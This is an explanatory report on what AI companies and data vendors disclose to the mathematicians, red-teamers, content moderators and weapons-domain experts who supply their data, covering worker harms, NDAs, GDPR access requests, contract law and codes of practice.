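A client can't tell a mathematician how much sooner her problem will bring about a dangerous ability, but it can tell her which uses of the problem it will allow, because that is its own decision. It can say whether it will train a model on her work, use it to choose between versions of a model, or use it only to test finished models. It also knows who will see the problem and the solution, and whether any other company can have them on the same terms.

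The AI company should also be able to say how often it will run the test. Epoch AI described OpenAI's ownership and access in its January 2025 statement but mentioned no limit on how often OpenAI could test its models. A mathematician who is happy to help measure one finished model a year might object to helping with weekly experiments.

Sometimes a client has a result to share. If it has trained a model with and without an earlier batch of 1,000 chemistry problems, it can tell the next group of chemists how much the score changed and how uncertain that figure is. It should make clear that this was the effect of the whole batch on one model, because the next batch may have a much smaller effect.

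A client that can't predict the effect shouldn't tell contributors that there won't be one. Even if "We will only use this for testing" is true, a mathematician could take it to mean that her work won't help build the next model. If the client plans to test every experimental version on her problem and keep the ones that do best, she needs to know that before she agrees.

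## What should red-teamers be told before they start?

The material red-teamers work with can harm them, unlike the problems mathematicians write for benchmarks. When red-teamers get a model to misbehave, they have to look at the result. Some also handle knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and many sign NDAs that stop them from publishing what they find. Before they agree to the work, they need to know what kind of material they will see and what the company will do with findings they may never be able to discuss.

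### How the work affects people

Psychologists know more about content moderators, who decide whether to remove disturbing posts, than about red-teamers. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company and found moderate to severe psychological distress in 24.4 per cent. Moderators who saw distressing content every day were clearly worse off than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The high response rate makes it unlikely that only the most troubled people replied, but the survey missed anyone who had already quit because of the work.

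*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) covers 166 moderators working for contractors, mostly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and a smaller American group. In both groups, about 26 per cent had questionnaire scores suggesting post-traumatic stress disorder, and 42 to 49 per cent had scores suggesting depression. The American moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder as data labellers and technical support workers. That figure is very rough because the American sample, including the comparison group, had only 45 people.

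Moderators who had a lower opinion of their workplace's culture also tended to be more depressed. A bad culture may cause depression, or depression may make people judge the culture more harshly. Either way, a tester has good reason to ask about hours, breaks and support as well as content.

Red-teaming could be harder on people than content moderation because testers help create the material that upsets them. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares testers to actors who play violent characters, and cites an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. The participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. Their reaction was weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text. Knowing that a chatbot isn't a person may therefore only partly protect a tester.

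In December 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* reported that there was little research on red-teamers themselves. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) has since measured the effects of red-teaming on 20 South Koreans from universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans look down on these universities, and each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express prejudice against people like them.

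Participants' distress rose sharply, and their opinion of how others saw their group fell, though their personal self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five had reactions, including a pounding heart and feelings of shame, that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 of the 20 wished the session had been longer, and participants described a sense of power from protecting their community.

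Because Kim and colleagues had no control group, they can't separate the effect of the prejudice from that of 45 minutes of hard mental work. They also measured distress straight after the task, which doesn't show whether it lasted. But they had turned away seven applicants with signs of trauma, so a less careful recruiter might see worse reactions. Many participants were distressed despite unusually good terms. The advertisement had warned them about the material, and they could stop at any time on full pay.

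### What workers, commissioners and platforms want

Some workers get no warning that they will see disturbing material. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) reports that Turkopticon, a nonprofit run by workers, told students about someone who unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide.

Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Worker Discretion Advised*, asked how platforms could warn people better. They held separate hour-long design sessions with 15 people who commission tasks, 11 crowdworkers and three platform employees. Keeping the groups apart let workers speak freely about the people who pay them. Each participant first described a real task and an ideal warning, then commented on mock-ups.

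The mock-ups varied in how specific the warning was. The vaguest labelled a task "sensitive", the next named the type of content, and the most specific gave examples and a severity rating. The mock-ups also varied in how much workers could opt out. Some gave them no choice, some gave them a single yes-or-no choice about sensitive tasks, and some let them filter particular subjects such as harassment. The researchers discussed with commissioners how much control the person writing the warning should have, and whether an AI system should suggest the wording.

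The three groups wanted different things at each point in the job.

| Point in the job | Workers | Commissioners | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing up | Protection from sensitive tasks | A large and varied workforce | Protection from liability |
| Choosing a task | Enough information to accept or refuse | People who accept | Keeping workers and commissioners |
| Doing the task | Freedom to stop | Finished tasks | Few abandoned tasks |
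| Getting paid | More for distressing work | Good answers | Low labour costs without losing workers |

Workers saw an opt-out as a promise. One said that if a worker refuses sensitive content, it "shouldn't be popping up anymore". Another thought explicit content was almost impossible to avoid and could accept a general opt-out that sometimes failed. But this worker wanted the platform to enforce a specific opt-out for racist material, which had harmed them personally. A platform manager said asking workers about their preferences gives the company "some cover". Another platform employee said reliable filters would need large collections of accurately labelled tasks. A platform without reliable filters should tell workers how often its opt-out fails.

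Several commissioners feared that clear warnings would drive workers away. One expected most workers to switch on a filter for sensitive tasks, leaving too few people for a study. Qian and colleagues didn't test whether this happens. Some workers disliked filters because they wanted to see every task and decide for themselves. Another commissioner said describing a task accurately should come before worrying about how many people complete it.

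People understood the word "sensitive" differently. One commissioner took it to mean private information about workers, while another thought of Netflix's nudity and violence warnings. A platform executive suggested giving odds instead, such as a 1 in 100 chance of seeing a particular kind of harmful content. A worker could use that figure to decide whether to take a job with hundreds of items.

A warning is also less useful to someone who can't stop. One worker found parts of a task so stressful that they wanted to skip them, but felt they had to finish. Other workers wanted partial payment if they stopped because of the content, and a commissioner thought this was reasonable because unfinished work was still useful.

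Pay caused more disagreement. One worker earned about $12.50 an hour for this kind of work, and several thought $30 to $50 would be fair. Some commissioners worried that higher pay would tempt people into tasks that would hurt them, and one wanted to keep any bonus out of public view. Hiding the bonus is a poor response to a reasonable worry, because workers need to know both the pay and the risk to compare tasks.

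The study is small, and the researchers found 21 of the participants through referrals. All participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union, so the study leaves out places such as Kenya and the Philippines, where many moderators work. It also probably missed people who had left because the work harmed them. The three platform employees worked for only two platforms. Qian and colleagues can therefore show what the groups disagree about, but not how common each view is.

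### Do warnings protect anyone?

Most research on content warnings concerns ordinary viewers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (2024) found that warnings made people more anxious before they saw negative material and did not reduce their distress when they saw it. The evidence on whether warnings led people to avoid the material was mixed.

In a later study, 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a week-long diary of the warnings they saw. Nearly 90 per cent of those who saw a warning went on to view the content, according to Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025). People with symptoms of trauma, anxiety or depression were no more likely than anyone else to avoid the content. Many said they were curious, and the researchers suspect that short, vague warnings increase that curiosity.

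Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording of a warning matters in *How to Design a Trigger Warning*. *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) describes an experiment in which 143 adults watched a 12-minute film with scenes of physical and sexual violence. One group had read a detailed warning that named the violence and the reactions it might cause. A second had read only that the film might be distressing, and a third had seen just an age restriction.

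All three groups were about equally anxious after the film. Over the next three days, people who had read the vague warning had more unwanted memories of it than those who had read the detailed one. People who had seen only the age restriction did not. The results are a good reason to avoid vague warnings, but they don't show that a detailed warning protects people better than no warning.

A viewer who sees a content warning is deciding whether to watch one video, but a red-teamer may be deciding whether to spend a month on a subject, and can weigh that against the pay and other jobs. The best argument for detailed warnings is that they help red-teamers make this decision. The company still has to reduce the harm by other means, such as shorter sessions and the right to stop without losing pay.

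Some projects leave even the warning to a vendor. *SURE* (2026), which presents a framework for AI safety, hired crowdworkers through a data company and told the company to explain that the data might contain harmful content and that the purpose was AI safety. Stating the purpose was useful, but unless the company added details, the workers got the kind of vague warning that did worst in the experiment.

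*Going PLACES* (2026) told the students who tested image generators, before recruitment and again at the start, that they could drop out without consequences. It also suggested precautions such as working in short sessions and taking frequent breaks. Repeating the option to drop out makes sense, because some people don't know what they can't bear until they have seen it. One worker who spoke to Qian and colleagues realised only after a task showed them a fight that they never wanted to see people getting injured.

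### What happens to the findings

Even a tester who isn't troubled by the content may object to how the company uses her results. It could fix the faults she finds, train its next model on her examples, or use them to test later models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that red-teaming tests the company's safeguards and also provides data for developing evaluations. OpenAI has also worked with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to find and fix security weaknesses in products such as ChatGPT Agent.

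A company can promise to tell red-teamers what it did about the faults they report, even though it can't promise to fix a fault before it knows what the fault is. When outside experts reviewed OpenAI's risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. It could give red-teamers the same kind of answer, at least in private.

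OpenAI has also published parts of its contracts with the outside organisations that test its models before release. These testers may use their work in noncommercial research, but must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Anything they discover with an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information, as do the contract's terms. One of the published clauses ends most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

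OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and several testers, including METR and Apollo Research, have published reports after review. But the published clauses don't limit its reasons for refusing permission to publish. A tester who finds a serious fault in a version that OpenAI never releases may have to stay quiet about it. An employee of one of these organisations may never see the contract, so her employer needs to explain these limits before she starts.

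### Who bears the legal risk

People who test public products without an invitation have no such contract and depend on the company's general policies. They risk a lawsuit, or losing the account they need for their research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that companies protect good-faith researchers from both. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved sole discretion to decide who had acted in good faith. A tester under such a policy can't be sure she is protected until the company decides. She would be much safer with a written list of what she may do.

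Before they start, invited testers need to know who is responsible for accidents, including whether they, their employer or the AI company is liable if a model damages someone else's computers during a test. Irregular, a firm that tests the hacking abilities of OpenAI's models, meant to isolate one set of tests from the internet, but OpenAI reported that a configuration error gave the models access.

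### What the test can prove

A red-teamer may find nothing wrong because the model is safe or because she had too little time or access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), that outside testers of o3 received early versions as well as final release candidates. For GPT-5, organisations working on biological and cyber risks could test the model with and without its safeguards, and several others could read its reasoning.

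How capable a model appears also depends on the tester's computing budget. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI cites a British government test of hacking ability. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still improving at the top of that range. A tester should therefore be told beforehand how many days she will have, which version and safeguards she will test, and how much computing power she can use.

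These details also matter because the company may cite a red-teamer's work as evidence that its product is safe. OpenAI summarises outside tests in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. It says no payment depends on the results, which removes one pressure on testers. But a tester needs permission to publish her own account of a test, while OpenAI can publish its summary at any time.

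OpenAI recommends in the playbook that test reports state the claim the test supports, the exact system the testers used, and the size of the budget. A company that cites a red-teamer's work should give readers the same details and let her correct its summary first. Someone who spent two days with an early version might not want her name used to vouch for the finished product, so she needs to know before she starts whether she can refuse.

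### Questions about dangerous knowledge

Virologists, chemists and other specialists also work with developers to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Some write test questions, and others try out the model themselves. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited experts to try their own biological scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to answer even harmful requests. The experts rated how much its answers would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

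A good test question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards can reveal which step is difficult, and the answer may explain how to do it, so there is a strong reason to keep both secret. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, summarises a paper in which its Canadian counterpart argues for openness about a test's purpose and methods but for withholding datasets on these hazards. As with FrontierMath, this secrecy does not justify keeping the expert who wrote the questions from knowing who holds them.

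She has more reason to ask than most contributors, because she may know things the developer doesn't. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that outside testing may be especially helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where developers may lack the data or expertise. When she writes down her questions and answers, she puts some of that knowledge on someone else's computers.

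Little is public about what these experts are told. At a minimum, they should know which organisations will hold the questions and which will hold the answers, how long each will keep them, and whether anyone can pass them on. They should also know whether the developer may train models on either. The developer could use the questions alone to teach a model to refuse, but training a model to give the correct answers could create the danger the expert was trying to measure.

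An independent organisation could keep the answers from the developer, as Epoch does for FrontierMath's holdout set, and report only the score. If the model ran on the developer's computers, the developer would still receive the questions and could store them unless it agreed not to. OpenAI says it has offered outside testers such an agreement "where needed", so an expert can ask whether one will cover her work.

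She should also find out whom she may warn if she discovers that a model gives real help with a dangerous experiment and the company plans to release it anyway. OpenAI's published contract clauses let testers disclose what a law or court requires, but make no exception for voluntarily warning a regulator or health agency. Other clauses or whistleblower laws may protect her, and she should know whether they do before she sees the model's answers.

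## What can contributors demand by law?

When a vendor won't name its client, a contributor can sometimes use the law to find out. Few of the relevant laws were written for AI data work, so she has to rely on rules about personal data, employment, contracts and AI safety. What she can find out depends heavily on where she lives and whether she counts as an employee.

| Route | Who can use it | Does it reach the client's name? | Does it reach the purpose? |
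|---|---|---|---|
| EU data access request | People in the EU and some outside it | Yes, if the client received her personal data | Only why companies use that data |
| EU rules on employment terms | Employees in the EU | Sometimes, for temporary agency workers | Only the nature of the job |
| EU Platform Work Directive | People doing platform work in the EU | No | No |
| Misrepresentation claim | Anyone whom a false statement led into a contract | Possibly, as evidence in a lawsuit | Possibly, as evidence in a lawsuit |
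| Public summaries of training data | Anyone | Rarely | In general terms |
| Whistleblower laws | Mostly employees, and contractors in the EU | No | No |

### Asking for your own data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people several ways to learn what companies do with information about them. Article 13 applies when a company collects data directly from a person, such as a chemist signing up to a platform. The company must tell her who it is, why it wants the data, and who will receive it. Article 14 requires much the same of a company that got her data from someone else. A client that receives the chemist's CV from a vendor, and decides for itself how to use it, would normally have to give her this information within a month.

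Article 15 of the GDPR lets contributors ask a company for a copy of their personal data and an explanation of how the company uses it. The company has one month to answer, or three if the request is complex.

This is her best way to learn the client's name. Under Article 13, a platform may describe recipients by category, such as "our customers". But the EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 ruling on a man who had asked the Austrian postal service who received his data. He was entitled to the recipients' actual identities, unless the postal service could not identify them or his request was manifestly unfounded or excessive.

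The right covers only recipients of personal data. If a vendor sends its client the chemist's CV, recorded interview or screenshots, she can ask for the client's name. If the client receives only her chemistry problems, whether she can ask depends on whether those are personal data too.

Two other rulings help her. In 2017 the Court decided that a candidate's written exam answers were his personal data, because they showed what he knew and how he thought. In 2025 it considered the case of an EU agency that had collected comments from people with a stake in a failed Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes, and passed the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. The Court held that the agency should have told people about a recipient like Deloitte when it collected their comments, even if Deloitte couldn't identify anyone. A vendor that delivers contributors' work under code numbers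 does something similar. But a judge might think a box drawn around a cyclist reveals much less about its author than an exam answer does.

The chemist can learn less about the purpose. She is entitled to know why a company uses her personal data, but the answer might be "to check your work and pay you". If her answers are personal data and the client trains a model on them, training is also a purpose. But the GDPR doesn't clearly entitle her to know what the finished model will do. A vendor may also withhold some details to protect trade secrets, though it can't refuse the whole request on those grounds.

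### What five moderators recovered

Workers outside the EU have used access requests too. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) describes how five former moderators in Kenya and Nigeria requested their files. Three had worked for Teleperformance, an outsourcing company based in Paris, and two for Sama, which is based in San Francisco and has offices in the Netherlands.

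In November 2024, the workers first asked the companies to confirm that they held data about the workers. The workers then listed the kinds of record they wanted and followed up as many as three times. Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied, not the GDPR. They released some documents after the workers pointed to the companies' European operations, and the exchange lasted until March 2025.

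Teleperformance made the workers use an online form that didn't let them request everything at once, and sent one of them a broken link. It also offered a link to their payslips, but two of the three no longer had working logins and the third couldn't download the files. The company told one worker that it had deleted records such as performance reviews, attendance logs and security footage.

Four of the five eventually received their terms of employment, three as a contract and one as an appointment letter. The fifth, a Teleperformance worker, got neither. The two Sama workers also received their NDAs, which Sama had not given them when it hired them.

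The documents described the work poorly. Teleperformance's documents called two workers customer service representatives, although both also moderated content. One of them had heard when hired that the job would be only translation. Sama used the title "Content Moderator" in its offer letter but not in the main contract. One Sama worker's file included a description of the work that never used the words "content moderation". It mentioned helping "our community" and "reports of potentially abusive content", but didn't warn that the material could be traumatic.

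Teleperformance's contracts referred to a job description that was missing from the files and allowed managers to change the duties. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20 per cent of monthly pay for meeting targets that the contracts did not specify. Kenya's Employment Act requires employers to put a job description in writing, so a worker there may not need European law to ask for one.

Tighanimine and colleagues don't report finding a client's name in any of the files. The audit shows that workers can use access requests to get their own terms, which matters if they have never had a copy, but it gives little reason to expect the files to show who ordered the work.

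The five workers also had help that most people lack, because the campaign group PersonalData.IO drafted their requests with them. All five had already spoken publicly about their jobs. Tighanimine and colleagues present the audit as a proof of concept and doubt that people without legal support would have overcome the obstacles.

Their claim that the GDPR covers any organisation processing personal data that flows into or out of the EU, wherever the people concerned live, is questionable. Article 3 is narrower. It covers companies that handle the data in connection with the activities of an EU office, offer goods or services to people in the EU, or monitor their behaviour there. Teleperformance's Paris headquarters makes the workers' argument easier, but Sama could reply that its Dutch office had nothing to do with the workers' files. No court settled the point, so the audit shows that persistence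 can work but doesn't establish that the companies were legally required to answer.

### When a company can refuse

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) concerns a man who subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and asked for his data 13 days later. When the optician refused, he claimed at least €1,000. The Court ruled that a company may refuse even a first request if it can prove that the person made it only to create a claim for compensation. He can get compensation only if he shows real damage, which can include uncertainty about what happened to his data.

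A contributor who wants to know where her data went is using the right of access for its ordinary purpose. Her position is less secure if she mainly wants evidence for a pay dispute. Gaudio and Nogarede (2025) found in *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond* that workers in several EU countries have often used access requests this way. In Palermo in 2020, a platform worker became the first in Italy to win recognition as an employee, partly with information from an access request.

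The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would let companies refuse or charge for requests from people who exploit their data rights for purposes other than data protection. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that a study by the European Trade Union Institute concluded the package would weaken the rights of all workers in the EU.

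The proposal is not yet law. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that national governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. Keeping it would help contributors who argue that their answers are personal data, but wouldn't by itself protect their right to use those answers in a pay dispute.

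### The complaints against Scale AI

The privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI on 27 October 2026, each on behalf of a worker on its Outlier platform. It sent two to Austria's regulator and one each to the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Scale AI has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). The four regulators could therefore reach different conclusions.

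noyb makes three allegations:

- Outlier runs advertising and analytics trackers while people work, and these send information about them to companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook.
- It makes workers repeatedly verify their identity with face scans through a company called Persona.
- It has left workers' requests for their own data unanswered. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, puts the number of workers who got no reply at four.

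The Dutch complaint includes a record of connections from a worker's device to several tracking services on 22 May 2026. The French complaint alleges that a tool called Fullstory logged cursor movements and typing, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The complaints draw on research that included 35 interviews and identified 16 tracking tools. Carrer's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026) reports that, according to this research, data also went to AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Such transfers wouldn't prove that those developers ordered the workers' tasks, because they also supply software that a platform might use.

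Scale AI calls the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It says that it discloses its data practices and requires contributors' consent for them, and that it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people correctly. On projects that use a separate screen-recording tool, contributors turn it on themselves.

Outlier's own notice about that screen-recording tool complicates the company's answer. As Popular AI points out, Scale AI says there that its legal basis for screen monitoring under the GDPR is "legitimate interests", not consent. That basis requires weighing a company's needs against the person's rights. Workers who decline monitoring can't do paid sessions on projects that require it. The notice covers only this tool, so it doesn't show whether the trackers are lawful.

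No regulator has ruled on the complaints. The allegation about unanswered requests matters most to a worker trying to identify a client. If the regulators uphold it, they can order Scale AI to reply, and under the Austrian postal ruling a worker who asks for the recipients' names should normally get them. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (noyb, 2026) names Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic among Scale AI's customers, but a worker can't tell from that list which of them ordered her task.

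### Employees and platform workers

EU employment law comes closer to a direct right to know the client's name. Under a 2019 directive on transparent working conditions, employers must describe the nature of the job in writing. A temporary work agency must also tell its workers which company they will be working for, as soon as it knows.

Even this right may not cover the client's identity. If an agency in the EU supplies a rater to GlobalLogic, which supervises her work on a Google product, the agency would have to name GlobalLogic but not necessarily Google. An independent contractor on a platform doesn't have this right.

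The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is meant to help people in that position. It covers platform work done in the EU, including work done entirely online, wherever the platform is based. If the facts suggest that a platform controls and directs someone, the law must presume that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must also explain their automated monitoring and decisions, and give written reasons when they suspend an account or refuse to pay.

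The directive does not require platforms to name their clients or say what the clients will do with the work. It could still help contributors find out, because platforms must give workers a way to communicate privately with one another and must not monitor those conversations. Outlier's workers say they are not allowed to discuss their suspicions about clients. A private channel would make it easier to share those suspicions, although an NDA might still restrict what workers could say.

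Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A contributor generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if her country is late, she may have to wait for its parliament to act.

In 2025, members of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, decided to prepare a binding convention on platform work and a nonbinding recommendation, with a final discussion planned for their June 2026 conference. Silva sees this as a way to set minimum standards for people who do AI data work through platforms. An ILO convention binds only countries that ratify it and normally comes into force a year after the second ratification, so no contributor could have relied on a text from that conference by the end of 2026.

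### When silence becomes misrepresentation

A contributor might also sue under contract law. In England, the United States and other common-law countries, someone can cancel a contract or claim damages if a false statement of fact led her to agree to it. But keeping quiet is usually lawful, even about something the other side would badly want to know.

English courts have applied this rule to hidden buyers. In *Dyster v Randall* (1926), a man knew the owners of some land would not sell to him, so he had a friend buy it. The court enforced the sale because the friend had not lied and the buyer's identity was not an important part of the deal. In *Archer v Stone* (1898), the seller had asked whether the buyer was acting for a particular person, and the buyer falsely said no. The court refused to enforce that sale.

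A recruiter who never mentions the client is like the friend in *Dyster*, and one who falsely denies that an AI company is involved is like the buyer in *Archer*. A contributor therefore has a practical reason to ask about the client, preferably in writing. If the recruiter declines to answer, the contributor at least knows that she is missing information, and if the recruiter lies, she has evidence of it.

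Silence can also be actionable in a few situations.

- The recruiter has told a half-truth. "A nonprofit runs this project" could be misleading if the recruiter knows that an AI company commissioned it and owns the results.
- A true statement has become false. If a vendor says that a dataset is for a university and then agrees to sell it to an arms manufacturer before the contributor signs, it must correct what it said.
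- The parties have a relationship of trust, like that between a lawyer and a client. Contributors and vendors rarely do. In *Greenberg*, the Florida case about donated tissue, the judge declined to impose a general duty on researchers to reveal their economic interests.

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, includes a broader rule. Silence can count as a false statement if one party knows the other is mistaken about a basic assumption of the contract, and staying quiet would breach reasonable standards of fair dealing. A mathematician could argue that she assumed no AI company would own her problem, but she would have to persuade a court that this was a basic assumption and not just something she would have liked to know.

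French law is more favourable to the contributor. Under article 1112-1 of the Civil Code, a party who knows information that is decisive for the other's consent must disclose it if the other is legitimately unaware of it. The information must have a direct and necessary link to the content of the contract or the identity of the parties. A vendor could reply that its client is neither a party to the contract nor part of its content, since the contributor's contract is with the vendor. Many platforms also choose another country's law in their terms.

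Under the common law, the contributor has to prove that the statement was false or misleading, that it mattered, and that she relied on it when she agreed. To win damages, she normally also has to show a loss. If she alleges fraud, she must prove that the recruiter knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true.

The loss is often too small to be worth suing over. A mathematician who charged $500 for a problem but would have asked an AI company for $1,500 could claim at most the $1,000 difference, and only if she proved that the company would have paid it. If she would have refused the work, she may have lost no money. She could try to cancel the contract and return the fee, but a court can't easily give her problem back once the client has trained a model on it.

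California's small claims courts hear individuals' claims of up to $12,500 without lawyers, but contributors face obstacles besides cost. A contributor can't know that anyone misled her about the client until she learns who the client is. She may also have agreed to private arbitration, or depend on the same platform for her next job. Joining other contributors would spread the cost, but a 2024 investigation that Silva cites found that one platform used by Google made workers give up the right to take collective legal action.

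A claim may be stronger when the false statement was about the job itself. The Teleperformance moderator who expected to do only translation could point to a specific promise and to harm from the material. But the promise was spoken, so it would be hard to prove, and the written contract let managers change the duties.

### Public summaries of training data

Two recent laws require AI developers to describe their training data publicly. A contributor could check these descriptions for the name of the vendor she worked for.

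California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of the datasets they used. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, how the datasets serve the system's purpose, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law counts testing and fine-tuning as part of training, so it may cover a benchmark that a developer uses to test its own models. But a developer can write the summary without naming every vendor, and the law doesn't let contributors demand more detail.

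The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. The summary covers fine-tuning as well as earlier training, so it should include expert data. But if a provider bought a private dataset from another company and the dataset's existence isn't publicly known, the provider can usually give only a general description of it. The summary is more useful to a publisher checking whether a developer copied its website than to a radiologist checking whether a developer used their 200 outlines.

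Both laws also require disclosure too late to help a contributor decide whether to take a job. A developer publishes its summary when it releases a model, perhaps many months after the contributor has been paid. She could use older summaries to see which vendors a developer has worked with, if the developer names them, but not to identify the client behind a new code name.

### What an NDA can't forbid

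The NDAs that Sama released to the two moderators show how broad such agreements can be. Sama called them "mutual", but they defined confidential information to include information about employees and anything related to the company's operations. Workers had to keep this information secret for five years after the job ended. Besides possibly claiming money from a worker, Sama could ask a court for an injunction, an order to keep quiet.

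Tighanimine and colleagues conclude that the agreements prevented workers from discussing their own hours, tasks and performance targets. A court might interpret the wording more narrowly, but few workers would risk testing this. One moderator's first copy lacked the page with clauses 4 to 11, which included the five-year term and the injunction clause. By comparison, OpenAI's published terms for outside testers end most confidentiality obligations after two years.

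Signing an NDA doesn't take away every right to speak. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who discuss pay and working conditions with one another, and a company can't remove this protection by contract. It doesn't cover genuine independent contractors, who do much of the work on platforms.

Contractors have a narrower protection under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. The act protects a contributor from trade-secret claims if she reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover naming the client on social media because she dislikes what the client does.

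The EU's whistleblower directive protects more people, including self-employed contractors and people who work for subcontractors. They can report breaches of EU law in areas such as data protection and product safety, and now breaches of the AI Act. No contract can waive that right. They normally have to report to the organisation or a public authority before going to the press. The directive protects disclosures about breaches of the law, so a contributor who learns that her client is a lawful weapons manufacturer may still have to keep the client's name secret.

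California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, also protects whistleblowers, but only employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. A safety tester on a developer's own staff could qualify, but an annotator at a vendor or an outside virologist whom the developer hired as a contractor wouldn't.

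The virologist might be the first to notice that a model gives real help with a dangerous experiment. In the EU she could report it if she had reasonable grounds to think the developer was breaching the AI Act. In California she would have to rely on other laws, and releasing the model might not break any of them. Before she tests the model, she should ask for a clause in her NDA that lets her warn a named public authority about a serious danger, even if she cannot show that anyone has broken the law.

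## What should a disclosure contain, and who would enforce it?

A virologist with rare knowledge may be able to negotiate her own clause in an NDA, but most contributors can't, so they depend on what clients and vendors choose to tell everyone. Several groups have written codes of practice for these companies or for experts who work with them, but none of the codes compared here requires a disclosure that covers the client, the ownership of the work, its purpose, its effect on AI capabilities and its risks.

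### What the codes ask for

Partnership on AI's *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services* (2021) has the best advice on naming the client. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, wrote the guide for companies that order data work. It advises them to build trust by "identifying yourself or the company you represent" in a task's name or description, to explain the task's purpose where possible, and to make sure consent forms and NDAs state "how the enrichment work results will be used".

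Partnership on AI then condensed its advice into the two-page *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022). Companies should pay a living wage, run a pilot, choose suitable workers, test the instructions and give workers a way to ask questions. The guidelines omit the advice to name the company. The data's purpose appears only in a companion document, the *Good Instructions Checklist for Data Enrichment Projects* (2022), which lists "Context of how this data will be used" among the things that instructions should always include.

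DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, helped develop the shorter guidelines and adopted them. *Best practices for data enrichment* (Paterson and Hawkins, 2022) lists the same five steps for DeepMind's researchers. None of the steps is to tell workers that DeepMind is the client or what it will do with their work.

Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, scores outsourcing firms out of ten for pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. Its principles, which Fairwork (2025) reprints in a report on Sama, require a contract to identify "the party employing the worker". A vendor can meet that requirement by naming itself, without telling workers who ordered the data.

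Mathematicians have a newer code, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. The Declaration asks mathematicians to weigh the ethical consequences of their research and to enter only outside partnerships that respect its values. It doesn't ask companies to tell contributors who is sponsoring a project, so a mathematician with a hidden sponsor could go against the Declaration without knowing it.

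| What a contributor might want to know | Partnership on AI | DeepMind | Fairwork | Leiden Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Name "the company you represent" (2021); silent in the 2022 guidelines | Silent | Name the employer; silent on the client | Silent |
| Who owns and sees the work? | Promise not to use work rejected without pay; otherwise silent | Silent | Silent | Model licences to protect authors; silent on commissioned work |
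| What is it for? | Explain "how this data will be used" | Silent in the five steps | Silent | No use as training data "without consent" |
| What does it do to AI capabilities? | Silent | Silent | Silent | Mathematicians should judge the consequences; silent on what companies must tell them |
| What are the risks? | Check how the vendor handles graphic material | Staff review each project's risks; silent on telling workers | Risks "flagged to workers before they accept the job" | Legal help for researchers who work with industry |

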